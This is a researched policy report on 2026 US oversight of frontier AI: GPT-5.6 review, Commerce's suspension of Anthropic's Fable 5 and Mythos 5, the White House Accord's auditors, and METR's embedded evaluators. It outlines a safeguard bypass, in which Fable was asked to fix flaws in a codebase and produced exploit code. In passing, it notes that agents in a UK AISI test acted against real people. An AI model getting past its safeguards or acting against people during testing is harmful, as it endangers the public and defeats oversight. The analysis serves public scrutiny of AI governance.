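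CAISI ran further tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had cleared a wide launch. OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" in response to concerns officials had flagged, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI to launch GPT-5.6 after making ‘many changes’*. He called the government's technical capabilities "impressive" in Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

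If Altman is right, the review led to changes in the product before release, whereas UK AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra led to no visible changes. But neither report describes the changes, so outsiders can't tell whether they fixed serious weaknesses or adjusted a few filters. Altman also had an incentive to speak well of the officials, because they would be reviewing his next model.

### Whether OpenAI could have refused

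The White House denied that it had approved anything. An official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models. The official cited the June order, which Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes as barring any mandatory federal licensing.

The clause does less than that description suggests. It prevents anyone from reading section 3 as the source of a licensing power, but agencies can still use their powers under other laws, which section 5 expressly preserves. Section 5 also rules out any right to enforce the order in court, so a company could not rely on the order to sue if officials kept a model for 60 days or treated their consent as compulsory.

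OpenAI knew what the government's other powers could do. Earlier in June, the Commerce Department had barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which in effect forced Anthropic to withdraw both models. Lutnick, who ran the department, didn't need to threaten anything when he called Altman to ask for more sign-offs. OpenAI said it was cooperating because this was "the strongest path to broader availability", and it probably wouldn't have put it that way if it thought it could simply launch.

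Some evidence suggests that OpenAI cooperated voluntarily. Axios' source said the company had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic withdrew its models, so fear of the same treatment can't explain why the cooperation began. OpenAI also stood to gain, because government testers might find flaws its own staff had missed, as they had with ChatGPT Agent, and it wanted a say in the framework that officials were still writing. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI described its situation as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's, though saying otherwise would have been imprudent while it was waiting for a wider launch.

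Sharing the model and restricting its customers seem to be separate questions. OpenAI seems to have shared GPT-5.6 willingly, but it publicly objected to the customer-by-customer approval and complied anyway. That looks like compulsion, although a single episode can't show what would have happened if the company had refused. The clearest evidence that such requests are voluntary would be a developer declining one, releasing its model and suffering no consequences.

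Informal pressure is a poor substitute for a formal rule, though people who want an outside check on frontier models may not mind it, since it comes closer to binding every developer than an invitation does. A licensing law would normally set out who needs a licence, how long the agency has to decide, and how to appeal. OpenAI had none of these protections with GPT-5.6, and the public had no assurance that the next company with an equally capable model would face the same scrutiny. The officials also avoided responsibility for the decision because they had never formally made it.

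### The unpublished framework

It would be unfair to judge the framework by GPT-5.6, which predates it. The White House announced on 3 August that it had completed the framework by the deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026). *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that on 4 August officials went through the finished version with a larger group that included Microsoft. Nvidia, which makes the chips most AI models run on, also sent staff.

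Companies that were not invited did not learn what the framework contained. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish it, citing three people familiar with the discussions. The order requires secrecy for the benchmark, but it requires neither secrecy nor publication for the framework. An official defended the approach by saying that the government need not broadcast something just because it is unclassified.

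The government has decent reasons to keep the benchmark secret. If it published the test problems, developers could train on them, deliberately or by accident, and the scores would mean little. The problems may also draw on unrepaired security flaws or on what intelligence agencies know about foreign hackers. The order still lets officials share assessments with developers "as appropriate".

Keeping the threshold secret is more likely to cause problems. Companies plan a model many months ahead and want to know early whether it will be covered. If they can find out only by asking, the ones with staff in Washington will find out first. Publishing the threshold has risks too, since a company might aim just below it or an adversary might learn which capabilities worry the NSA.

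None of these arguments gives much reason to keep the framework itself secret. An attacker gains little from learning how a company applies for review or what qualifies someone as a trusted partner, but smaller developers lose a good deal by not knowing. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported critics' warning that the government may be quietly deciding who gets a head start. In September, a coalition of groups from the left and the right called for the framework to be published. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) pointed out that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. The three companies that commented on the draft are among those with the most to gain from rules that suit large developers. That doesn't show that they got such rules, but their rivals have no way to check whether they did.

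The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objected that outsiders would not know the evaluation criteria, the companies involved or the reasoning behind any result. The Next Web argued that classified benchmarks, undisclosed thresholds and a 30-day preview amount to a de facto gate that companies cannot publicly evaluate or challenge. Allied governments also did not know whether any of them could be a trusted partner.

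The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and the White House does not appear to have published it since. Altman said that OpenAI had submitted GPT-6 Astra for review and called the process "productive". Neither the government nor a developer has to publish the results or disclose that a review took place. Unless someone involved chooses to tell them, outsiders therefore cannot learn whether a later model, such as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, was reviewed.

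Administration officials also told CAISI to pause its public reports on model reviews while agencies carried out the June order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relayed a Wall Street Journal story based on unnamed sources. The pause probably explains at least part of the silence that members of Congress asked about in August. It leaves the American public to rely largely on the British government and the developers for test results on American models.

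The government could keep the test problems classified and still publish the procedure, the rules for choosing partners, and a list of the models it had reviewed and how long each review took. A company that suspected officials of delaying its model for political reasons could then compare its treatment with its rivals'. At present, it would have to either trust the officials or complain about them, knowing that they will also review its next model.

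## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreigners access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two models it had released three days earlier. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. Most users regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July. The department acted under export control law. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, notes that the government had never before enforced that law against access to an AI model.

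### Launch, shutdown and return

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Fable, the public version, came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that look like dangerous cyber work. Mythos has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few Project Glasswing partners for defensive work.

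Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way around some of Fable's safeguards, and the government learned of their report. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) reports that Amodei and administration officials had a series of tense calls on Friday 12 June. At 5:21 p.m. Washington time that day, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Lutnick. The letter required Anthropic, until further notice, to get a licence before providing either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to the text quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026).

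The letter threatened criminal charges if Anthropic did not comply, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. The law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) says the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had disabled both models by midnight.

Mythos came back first. On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of trusted organisations from its licence requirement, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Anthropic described the organisations as American ones that run and defend critical infrastructure. On 30 June Lutnick lifted the controls on both models, and the next day Anthropic reopened Fable to users worldwide. It was still negotiating with the government over access to Mythos for its other partners.

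### How an export rule took the models offline

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which goods, software and technical information companies need a licence to export. Under its "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. For example, showing a controlled design to a German engineer in Texas counts as exporting it to Germany.

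BIS usually has to go through a slow public process to make a new rule, but it can impose a licence requirement on a single company immediately by sending it an "is informed" letter. The Fable letter was one of these. BIS had previously used them to block sales of advanced chips to China.

Unlike a chip maker, which can check where it ships its products, Anthropic had no reliable way to verify the nationality of its hundreds of millions of users in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreigners in the United States who were not permanent residents. With so little time and possible criminal charges, the only safe way to comply was to turn the models off. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, and Rozenshtein warned that controls on staff access could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

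Whether the order was lawful depends largely on whether using a model counts as exporting it. A Fable user sends a prompt and gets a reply, while the model's weights stay on the company's servers. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that House members thought BIS lacked the power to do so.

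Commerce could argue that access to Fable gives away the technology indirectly, because a rival can train its own model on Fable's answers, a technique called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* answers this well by pointing to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. The deemed-export rule leaves out object code, even though a skilled person can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. If that possibility does not make sharing object code an export, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make a chat with Fable one.

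The letter also cited a rule on military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Freifeld and Shepardson report in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* that Lutnick wrote that officials feared such users could deploy the models. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave this fear some factual basis, but calls the worldwide ban unprecedented. A ban on a few countries would have been easy to evade, since a Russian spy could open an account in Denmark. But if that justifies barring every foreigner, the rule's list of countries does little to limit its reach for any online service.

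Other lawyers were more sympathetic to the government. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless sets out the argument that export controls have always covered intangible technology and are meant for civilian products with military uses, such as frontier models. Rozenshtein found the legal framework at least plausible, partly because some of a model's answers could be controlled information if they helped someone carry out a cyberattack. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which may have helped it avoid a court ruling.

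### The dispute over the weakness

Rozenshtein summarises the government's side as given by David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown how to get past Fable's safeguards, and that Anthropic refused when officials asked it to fix the weakness or withdraw the model. He claimed that the weakness gave users the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety.

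Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, published the day the letter arrived, describes a much smaller problem. According to the statement, officials had given the company only verbal evidence of a technique that essentially involved asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The demonstration Anthropic reviewed had found a few minor flaws that were already known. The company distinguished this kind of narrow bypass from a universal one, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities and which no tester had found. The statement does not mention a request to fix or withdraw the model, and it calls the episode a misunderstanding.

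Anthropic later disclosed that in one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, a detail its first statement had left out. But every other model Anthropic tried could produce the same demonstration, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

That is good evidence that the examples in Amazon's report were not dangerous in themselves. It is weaker evidence about what a determined attacker could have done with the same technique, since the examples show only what Amazon's researchers tried. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos apart. It also reports that researchers at CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department, tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, their assessment conflicts with Commerce's view that the old safeguards were too weak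 to leave in public use.

### What Anthropic gave in return

Working with the government, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. The new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, which inconveniences customers to prevent something that Anthropic regards as routine defensive work.

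Anthropic also made broader promises. It will give the government expanded early access to models that advance national security capabilities and to their safeguards, with Anthropic engineers working alongside the testers. It also promised to report significant bypasses and misuse, and to provide computing power for government tests. According to The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls*, Lutnick reserved the right in his letter of 30 June to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to meet its commitments.

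Many of these promises are sensible, and some continue work that Anthropic was already doing. But the company made them to Lutnick while he was keeping its best public model off the market, and outsiders cannot tell how much it would have offered otherwise. The known concessions, at least, all concerned security.

Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a common scale for the severity of bypasses. The draft would score each bypass on how much it adds to what attackers can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. Amazon's technique would presumably score low on the first criterion, since weaker models found the same flaws. If both sides had accepted such a scale before June, they could have argued about a score instead of whether Fable was a cyber weapon.

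### What Commerce left unexplained

On 18 June, two Republican and two Democratic members of the House sent Lutnick twelve questions, listed in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked what evidence and technical tests he had relied on, whether other public models had the same capability, and whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem. They also asked who would decide when the models could return, and by what criteria.

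One question concerned the interagency consultation and public notice that the members believed the 2018 export control law required. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that no interagency review had taken place and none was required, according to S&P Global (2026).

The inclusion of Mythos is also puzzling. The reported weakness was in Fable's safeguards, yet the order also took Mythos away from partners Anthropic had chosen because it trusted them. Two weeks later the government restored access for some of them, after Anthropic had worked with officials on what *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) called undisclosed risks. Officials may have been worried about foreign staff or overseas partners, but they could have written a narrower order to address that.

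The department also did not explain why it had singled out Anthropic. It reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after a dispute over using AI for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and Pete Hegseth, the Defense Secretary, publicly celebrated the June order. It is reasonable to suspect retaliation, but this has not been proven. Amazon's report was real, and a government intent on punishing Anthropic would probably not have relented after 18 days. A written explanation might have settled whether the order was retaliatory.

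### The case for acting quickly

Someone who gets past the safeguards of a model that is very good at hacking could cause serious damage within hours, so a process with hearings and long exchanges of documents would be too slow. Export control law let officials take a widely used model offline in one evening. Neither the testing agreements nor the executive order signed ten days earlier would have allowed that.

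The episode also shows why a power to act after release could be useful. Anthropic reported that the US government, UK AISI and others had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before launch, but Amazon's technique still became a national security matter within three days of release. Pre-release testing will always miss something, because the public includes many more people than any testing team, and some are very persistent.

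R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* objects that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, such as shipments that inspectors can trace. This is too strong, because a model that runs on its developer's servers also has a very effective chokepoint, as the events of 12 June showed. The objection holds for models whose weights anyone can download. The order also did nothing about Kimi K2.7, which could reproduce the flaws that had caused the alarm.

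### The costs, and the missing rules

Cybersecurity defenders lost access to the models along with everyone else. By 14 June, more than 120 security and technology professionals had signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls and commit to a new process for assessing AI risk, according to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*. Foreign customers learned that an American official could cut them off without notice. A later Lawfare article said the loss of trust would outlast the ban, and noted that the Japanese company Sakana was advertising a model "without the risk of export controls".

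William Reinsch, who once ran export administration at the Commerce Department, had seen this pattern before with satellites, encryption and semiconductors. In *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, he explains that overly strict controls push buyers towards other suppliers and encourage other countries to develop alternatives, while overly loose ones let dangerous technology reach hostile governments. He sees no clear way to avoid both errors. He expected Anthropic to satisfy the government with better protections and testing, as it did, but doubted that any such fix could be permanent.

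If Reinsch is right about that, officials need to decide how bad a weakness must be before they withdraw a model. Anthropic argued that every developer's safeguards have narrow bypasses, so recalling a model over any one of them would essentially halt all new releases. Commerce never published a standard that would answer this objection.

The need for speed does not justify the rest of the procedure. Officials could have suspended the models that evening, given Anthropic their evidence in confidence, and let the order expire after two weeks unless they justified an extension before a judge. Instead, the models had to stay off until the department changed its mind. The letter allowed Anthropic to apply for a licence, but the House members had to ask what the criteria were and how long a decision would take. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, whose author supports reviewable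 AI oversight, called export control "the fastest and least answerable instrument" the administration had.

Anthropic's statement of 12 June supported letting the government block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law, and the company has proposed that a court decide on suspensions. Mayer Brown suggests a smaller improvement within existing law. BIS could publish the technical features that concern it as a new control category, so that every developer can see whether its own model is at risk.

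In October the Cato Institute argued that the executive can now remove a model without publishing its reasons, meeting any threshold or facing an appeal. Cato regards much AI development and use as expression protected by the First Amendment. It fears that this or a future administration could call a model dangerous when its real objection is that the model is "too woke" or spreads what officials consider misinformation. Nothing public suggests that opinions in Fable's output influenced the June order. Cato goes too far in claiming that a company cannot turn to the courts, since one of Anthropic's customers sued, partly on free-speech grounds. But a judge would find it hard to detect a political motive behind an order that gives so few reasons, and a company losing revenue every day may prefer to settle.

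According to Cato, Emil Michael, vice chair of the White House's "Super Intelligence Task Force", has said the government will probably impose export controls again if a company does not "cooperate". The stated reason for the June controls was the danger that foreign intelligence services would use a particular model. Michael's test is how a company behaves towards the government, so a company could fail it without having released anything dangerous. The threat also puts pressure on developers to sign any agreement that the administration calls voluntary, because a developer that declines cannot be sure officials won't count this as a failure to cooperate.

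## The White House Accord and its external auditors

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document on how AI developers should check their own models. Under the accord, each company should bring in an outside auditor, but neither the auditor nor the government has authority over releases. When a reporter asked Trump whether the accord was binding, he said he thought it was "morally binding", according to Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026).

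The six companies that signed the accord were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

### Four layers of checking

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the accord's text. Under the accord, each company should have internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. The controls should cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and keep models from hacking into systems. An internal team should check that the controls work and that staff fix any problems. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" should also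 assess the controls. An independent committee of the board should receive the reports and make sure the company acts on them.

Banks and manufacturers have long worked this way, as an article in the National Law Review points out. The accord also covers more than the June executive order, which applies only to models with strong hacking abilities and deals with the weeks before release.

The board committee could make a real difference inside a company. A manager trying to meet a launch date may overrule a safety team that finds a fault, but a report to the directors bypasses that manager. However, the accord doesn't specify what the committee should do about a serious problem. The committee's independence may also be limited in practice. At Meta, for example, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes and can replace any director.

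AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* noted that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. Anthropic's policy, for instance, already includes a yearly outside check.

### What an auditor could find

Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what they are intended to do.

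Checking whether controls operated as intended would catch some failures but could miss others, as two cases from the summer of 2026 show. A competent auditor would report the missing reasoning summaries in UK AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, because a control had plainly stopped working. But in UK AISI's own July incident, agents acted against real people during tests that the institute had set up with open internet access and no live monitoring. If a developer's tests had the same setup and the same result, an auditor could truthfully report that everything had operated as intended.

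To catch the second kind of failure, an auditor needs a standard for judging whether the controls are good enough, and the accord doesn't contain one. The National Law Review article adds that the accord doesn't set qualifications for auditors, a test of their independence, methods, or rules on what they must report. The company chooses the auditor and presumably pays for the audit.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes how external audits could go wrong. A firm might help design a company's controls and then audit them, or agree to examine very little and issue a pass that customers mistake for a general endorsement. She wants auditors to disclose their commercial ties before they start, work to defined criteria and submit to outside quality review. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI audits, so rules that favoured established, accredited firms would probably bring her business,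 but her examples are still convincing. She also concedes that auditors may not understand how models behave, and that the people who do may know little about auditing a company.

The accord also attaches no consequence to a bad finding. PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House's Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* notes that companies don't have to publish their audit results either. Suppose an auditor discovers a week before a launch that the system for detecting cyber misuse misses half of all attacks. The board committee could postpone the launch or accept management's assurance that a fix is coming. Either way, the company doesn't have to tell its customers, CAISSI or the next auditor. UK AISI can at least publish its findings, as it did with Astra.

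### The deadlines set in December

The accord itself set no dates, but administration officials and representatives of the six companies agreed on some at a meeting on 3 December. The White House announced them in a statement, which CNA (2026) quoted in part. Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026) reported further details. The promises vary in strength.

| Step | Date | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
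| Form an internal team and hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 | The companies "agreed" to do it |
| Announce a plan and timetable for technical controls | 31 December 2026 | The companies agreed to announce the plan, not to have the controls working |
| Adopt minimum standards for internal controls | 31 January 2027 | The companies "committed" to it |
| Hold a board committee meeting to review compliance | 31 January 2027 | The companies "will aim" to do it |

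The auditors are due a month before the minimum standards, so at first they may have only each company's existing policies to audit against. The first board review could also take place before some of the controls exist, in which case the directors would be reviewing a plan. That is worth doing, but it would give them little evidence about whether a model is safe to release.

The companies agreed to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. According to Folha de Pernambuco, they also stressed that auditing the controls requires standards, but they do not appear to have set a date for writing those standards. Without them, a company that pays for a short review of its paperwork could meet the December deadline just as well as one that gives a skilled team months of access.

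Still, the dates make the accord easier to check. On 1 January anyone can ask each company whether it has hired an auditor, who the auditor is and what the contract covers. A company that won't answer will struggle to persuade people that its audit is serious.

### Who supervises the accord

No agency is formally responsible for making sure the companies comply. At the signing, Trump said he would name someone to oversee the agreement and suggested a committee of about ten people, according to AP. On 4 October he announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists the other leaders as Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Emil Michael of the Department of War, and Scott Kupor, the head of the government's personnel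 office.

The Force has to coordinate federal policy and, within 120 days, write a report on AI's risks and opportunities. That deadline would be about 1 February 2027, just after the last of the accord's deadlines. The Force also held the December meeting, according to The News International's *Trump administration's latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026). So it supervises the accord by meeting the companies and asking about progress, but its announced duties don't let it inspect a company or demand an audit report.

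Its members have other kinds of leverage. A company that skipped its audit might worry more about Michael's threat of new export controls than about anything in the accord. But nobody has published what he would count as a failure to cooperate.

The administration also has a stake in the accord looking successful. The vice president used the signing to promote working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). If officials announced that a signatory had ignored its promises, they would undermine their own case against regulation.

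### What the law on deceptive statements could do

A voluntary promise can have legal consequences if a company misleads customers about keeping it. The Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive practices in commerce. Under the FTC's long-standing policy, the agency has to show that a statement or omission was likely to mislead reasonable customers and was material, meaning likely to affect their choices. It does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or that anyone was harmed.

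Materiality would probably be the easiest part to establish. Desai writes that executives choosing an AI supplier need to know who assessed it and what the assessment left out.

Finding a false statement would be harder. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, whose author used to negotiate binding security agreements with companies for the US committee on foreign investment, notes that the signatories "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers. They use "will" only when they promise to meet regularly. If a company failed to adopt the layers, that wouldn't make the signatories' statement of belief false.

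In one stronger line, the accord says the companies "are committed to doing this", but missing a commitment isn't automatically deception. The FTC would need evidence that the company never intended to keep its word, or that it kept giving customers the impression that it was complying after it had stopped. The December promise to hire an auditor is more useful as evidence, because a company has either hired one or it hasn't. The promise to "aim" for a board meeting is close to useless, since a company can miss the date and still have aimed for it.

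The FTC's best case would probably come from later advertising. If a company told customers that independent experts had confirmed its safeguards, when the experts had examined two of ten controls and found one broken, the FTC could argue that the omission made the claim misleading. A company that said nothing about its audit would be much safer, so the law gives companies a reason to disclose less, and the accord does nothing to counter it.

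A company might not pay much for a first offence. The FTC can order it to stop making a claim, but in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) the Supreme Court ended the agency's quickest way of recovering money for consumers. The FTC can still use a slower process, but it must show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. Large fines usually follow the violation of an earlier order. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 for breaking a 2012 privacy order. The 2012 order had also required regular outside assessments of Facebook's privacy programme, so the FTC could end up requiring audits of a company that lied about a voluntary one.

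None of this works well as a way to block a release. Investigations often take years, and the natural remedy for a false claim about a model is to order the company to stop making the claim, which leaves the model available. In 2021 the FTC made the photo app Everalbum delete face-recognition models, but Everalbum had built them using the photos of people it had misled. As a leader of the Force, Ferguson should know exactly what the companies promised, but enforcing those promises as head of the FTC would require him to accuse one of the president's partners of breaking its word.

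### The promises of 2023

The White House made a similar effort in July 2023, when President Biden secured voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to CMSWire's *Biden Bags Big Seven*, the companies promised to test internally and externally for dangers such as biological and cyber misuse, share information with governments and one another, and protect unreleased models against theft and leaks. Other companies joined later, bringing the total to 16. Of the six companies that signed the 2026 accord, only xAI did not join the 2023 commitments.

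A review from the summer of 2024, described in FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*, found that the companies had made progress on their promises about adversarial testing, cybersecurity, insider threats and watermarking AI-generated content. They had done less to report publicly on what their systems could do and to give outsiders a way to report problems. FedScoop cautioned that the companies might have made some of this progress without the pledges.

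*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. The average score was 52%, and OpenAI's was the highest at 83%. The average for protecting model weights was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Because the scores measure disclosure, a company with good security could score zero by saying nothing about it. That could explain why the 2024 review was more favorable about cybersecurity. Two years after the companies made their commitments, though, outsiders couldn't tell whether a company that disclosed nothing was protecting its model weights.

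An external auditor could solve this problem by confirming that the weights are secure without revealing how they are protected. But the auditor's conclusion has to be public to help anyone outside the company.

The 2023 commitments were also politically fragile. After Trump won the 2024 election, FedScoop asked all 16 companies whether they would keep their commitments. Only some said they would, and Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. The 2026 accord could lose its force in the same way when Trump leaves office, or sooner if he loses interest.

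### Should the industry write the standards?

Defenders of the accord make a good argument that developers know things about their models that regulators don't, and that a law prescribing each safeguard could be out of date within months. The National Law Review article suggests that a general duty to have effective controls and independent tests would stay current longer. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" towards self-regulation, though he thinks it leaves questions open. Zuckerberg, who is not a neutral judge, said the accord should give people more confidence in the technology.

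Critics reply that the companies have kept the most important choices for themselves. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that they remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Nautilus' *"Morally Binding" AI Safety Pledge Mocked* collects similar complaints, including one from the AI governance specialist Luiza Jarovsky that the accord never defines "alignment" or "robust internal controls". Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of the industry, pointed out that it also omits any slowing of development. Amodei had called for a slowdown weeks earlier, when he and Altman also pledged to host outside evaluators. He signed the accord anyway, but told reporters that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

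The argument from expertise supports leaving only some decisions about audits to the industry, which is less than its supporters need. Designing a test of whether a model can evade its monitors takes a specialist. Lawmakers don't need that expertise to decide that an auditor may not review its own work, or that someone outside the company should see the report. They could settle those matters and leave the technical tests to the industry, and the signatories themselves accept that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps".

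The companies may also face legal risk if they go much further by themselves. Crowell & Moring warns that regular meetings between competitors to set standards could raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. A shared checklist for auditors would be fairly easy to defend in court, but an agreement to hold back any model that failed its audit would be much harder, because competitors would be jointly deciding what not to sell.

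## Outside evaluators working inside AI companies

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting a team of outside evaluators inside the company on a continuing basis. The external auditor in the White House Accord, which he signed 17 days later, could check the controls in a single visit. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wanted "embedded" evaluators to have ongoing access much like an employee's. They would check whether the company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help judge the alignment of models during and after training.

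The essay argued more broadly that AI companies should slow down, but outsiders can't easily check whether a company keeps a promise to do so. Customers and rivals can't see, for example, whether Anthropic's staff keep to the 14-day wait the company announced in November, but someone working alongside them could. Amodei also expected companies to find it easier to set voluntary standards together if embedded evaluators could verify who was following them, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

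Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that Sam Altman called the evaluators a good idea and said OpenAI would host them too. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely, but questioned whether the industry should police itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. His question also applies to embedded evaluators, because Anthropic picked its own.

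### METR's terms at Anthropic

It picked METR, the non-profit that also agreed to review UK AISI's July incident. Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, founded METR in 2022, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that METR's team had begun to get employee-like access.

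Six METR employees now have Anthropic computers, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of the company's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic's staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment. Their access excludes customer data, legally privileged material and details of the models' architecture, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

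METR can publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed beforehand. METR can tell the public what sort of information it removed and whether it thinks the removal was justified, without revealing the information itself. A company that used redactions to hide something embarrassing would therefore risk METR saying so publicly.

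METR's president, Chris Painter, describes the organisation as accountable to the public. It isn't part of any regulator, and the job Amodei described gives it no power to delay a training run or a release. If METR's team concluded a week before launch that a model was unsafe, it could warn Anthropic's executives and publish what it was allowed to publish, but the executives would still decide whether to release the model.

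Anthropic sorts outside evaluators into three tiers, with METR in the top one. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but can still publish without permission. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic is also working with the consultancy Accenture and has held early talks with Hugging Face.

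Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs countered that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners, who rotate and follow procedures tested over decades. He argued that six people would spend most of their time just keeping up with Anthropic's internal documents, and that whatever they didn't reach would go unreviewed. He still preferred the arrangement to having none, and proposed judging it by whether the team grows as the models become more capable.

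Six evaluators probably can't read everything, but they can still be useful. Staff who know that an outsider might open any file have some reason to be honest in what they write. This works only if the evaluators choose which files to open.

### What more access lets an evaluator find

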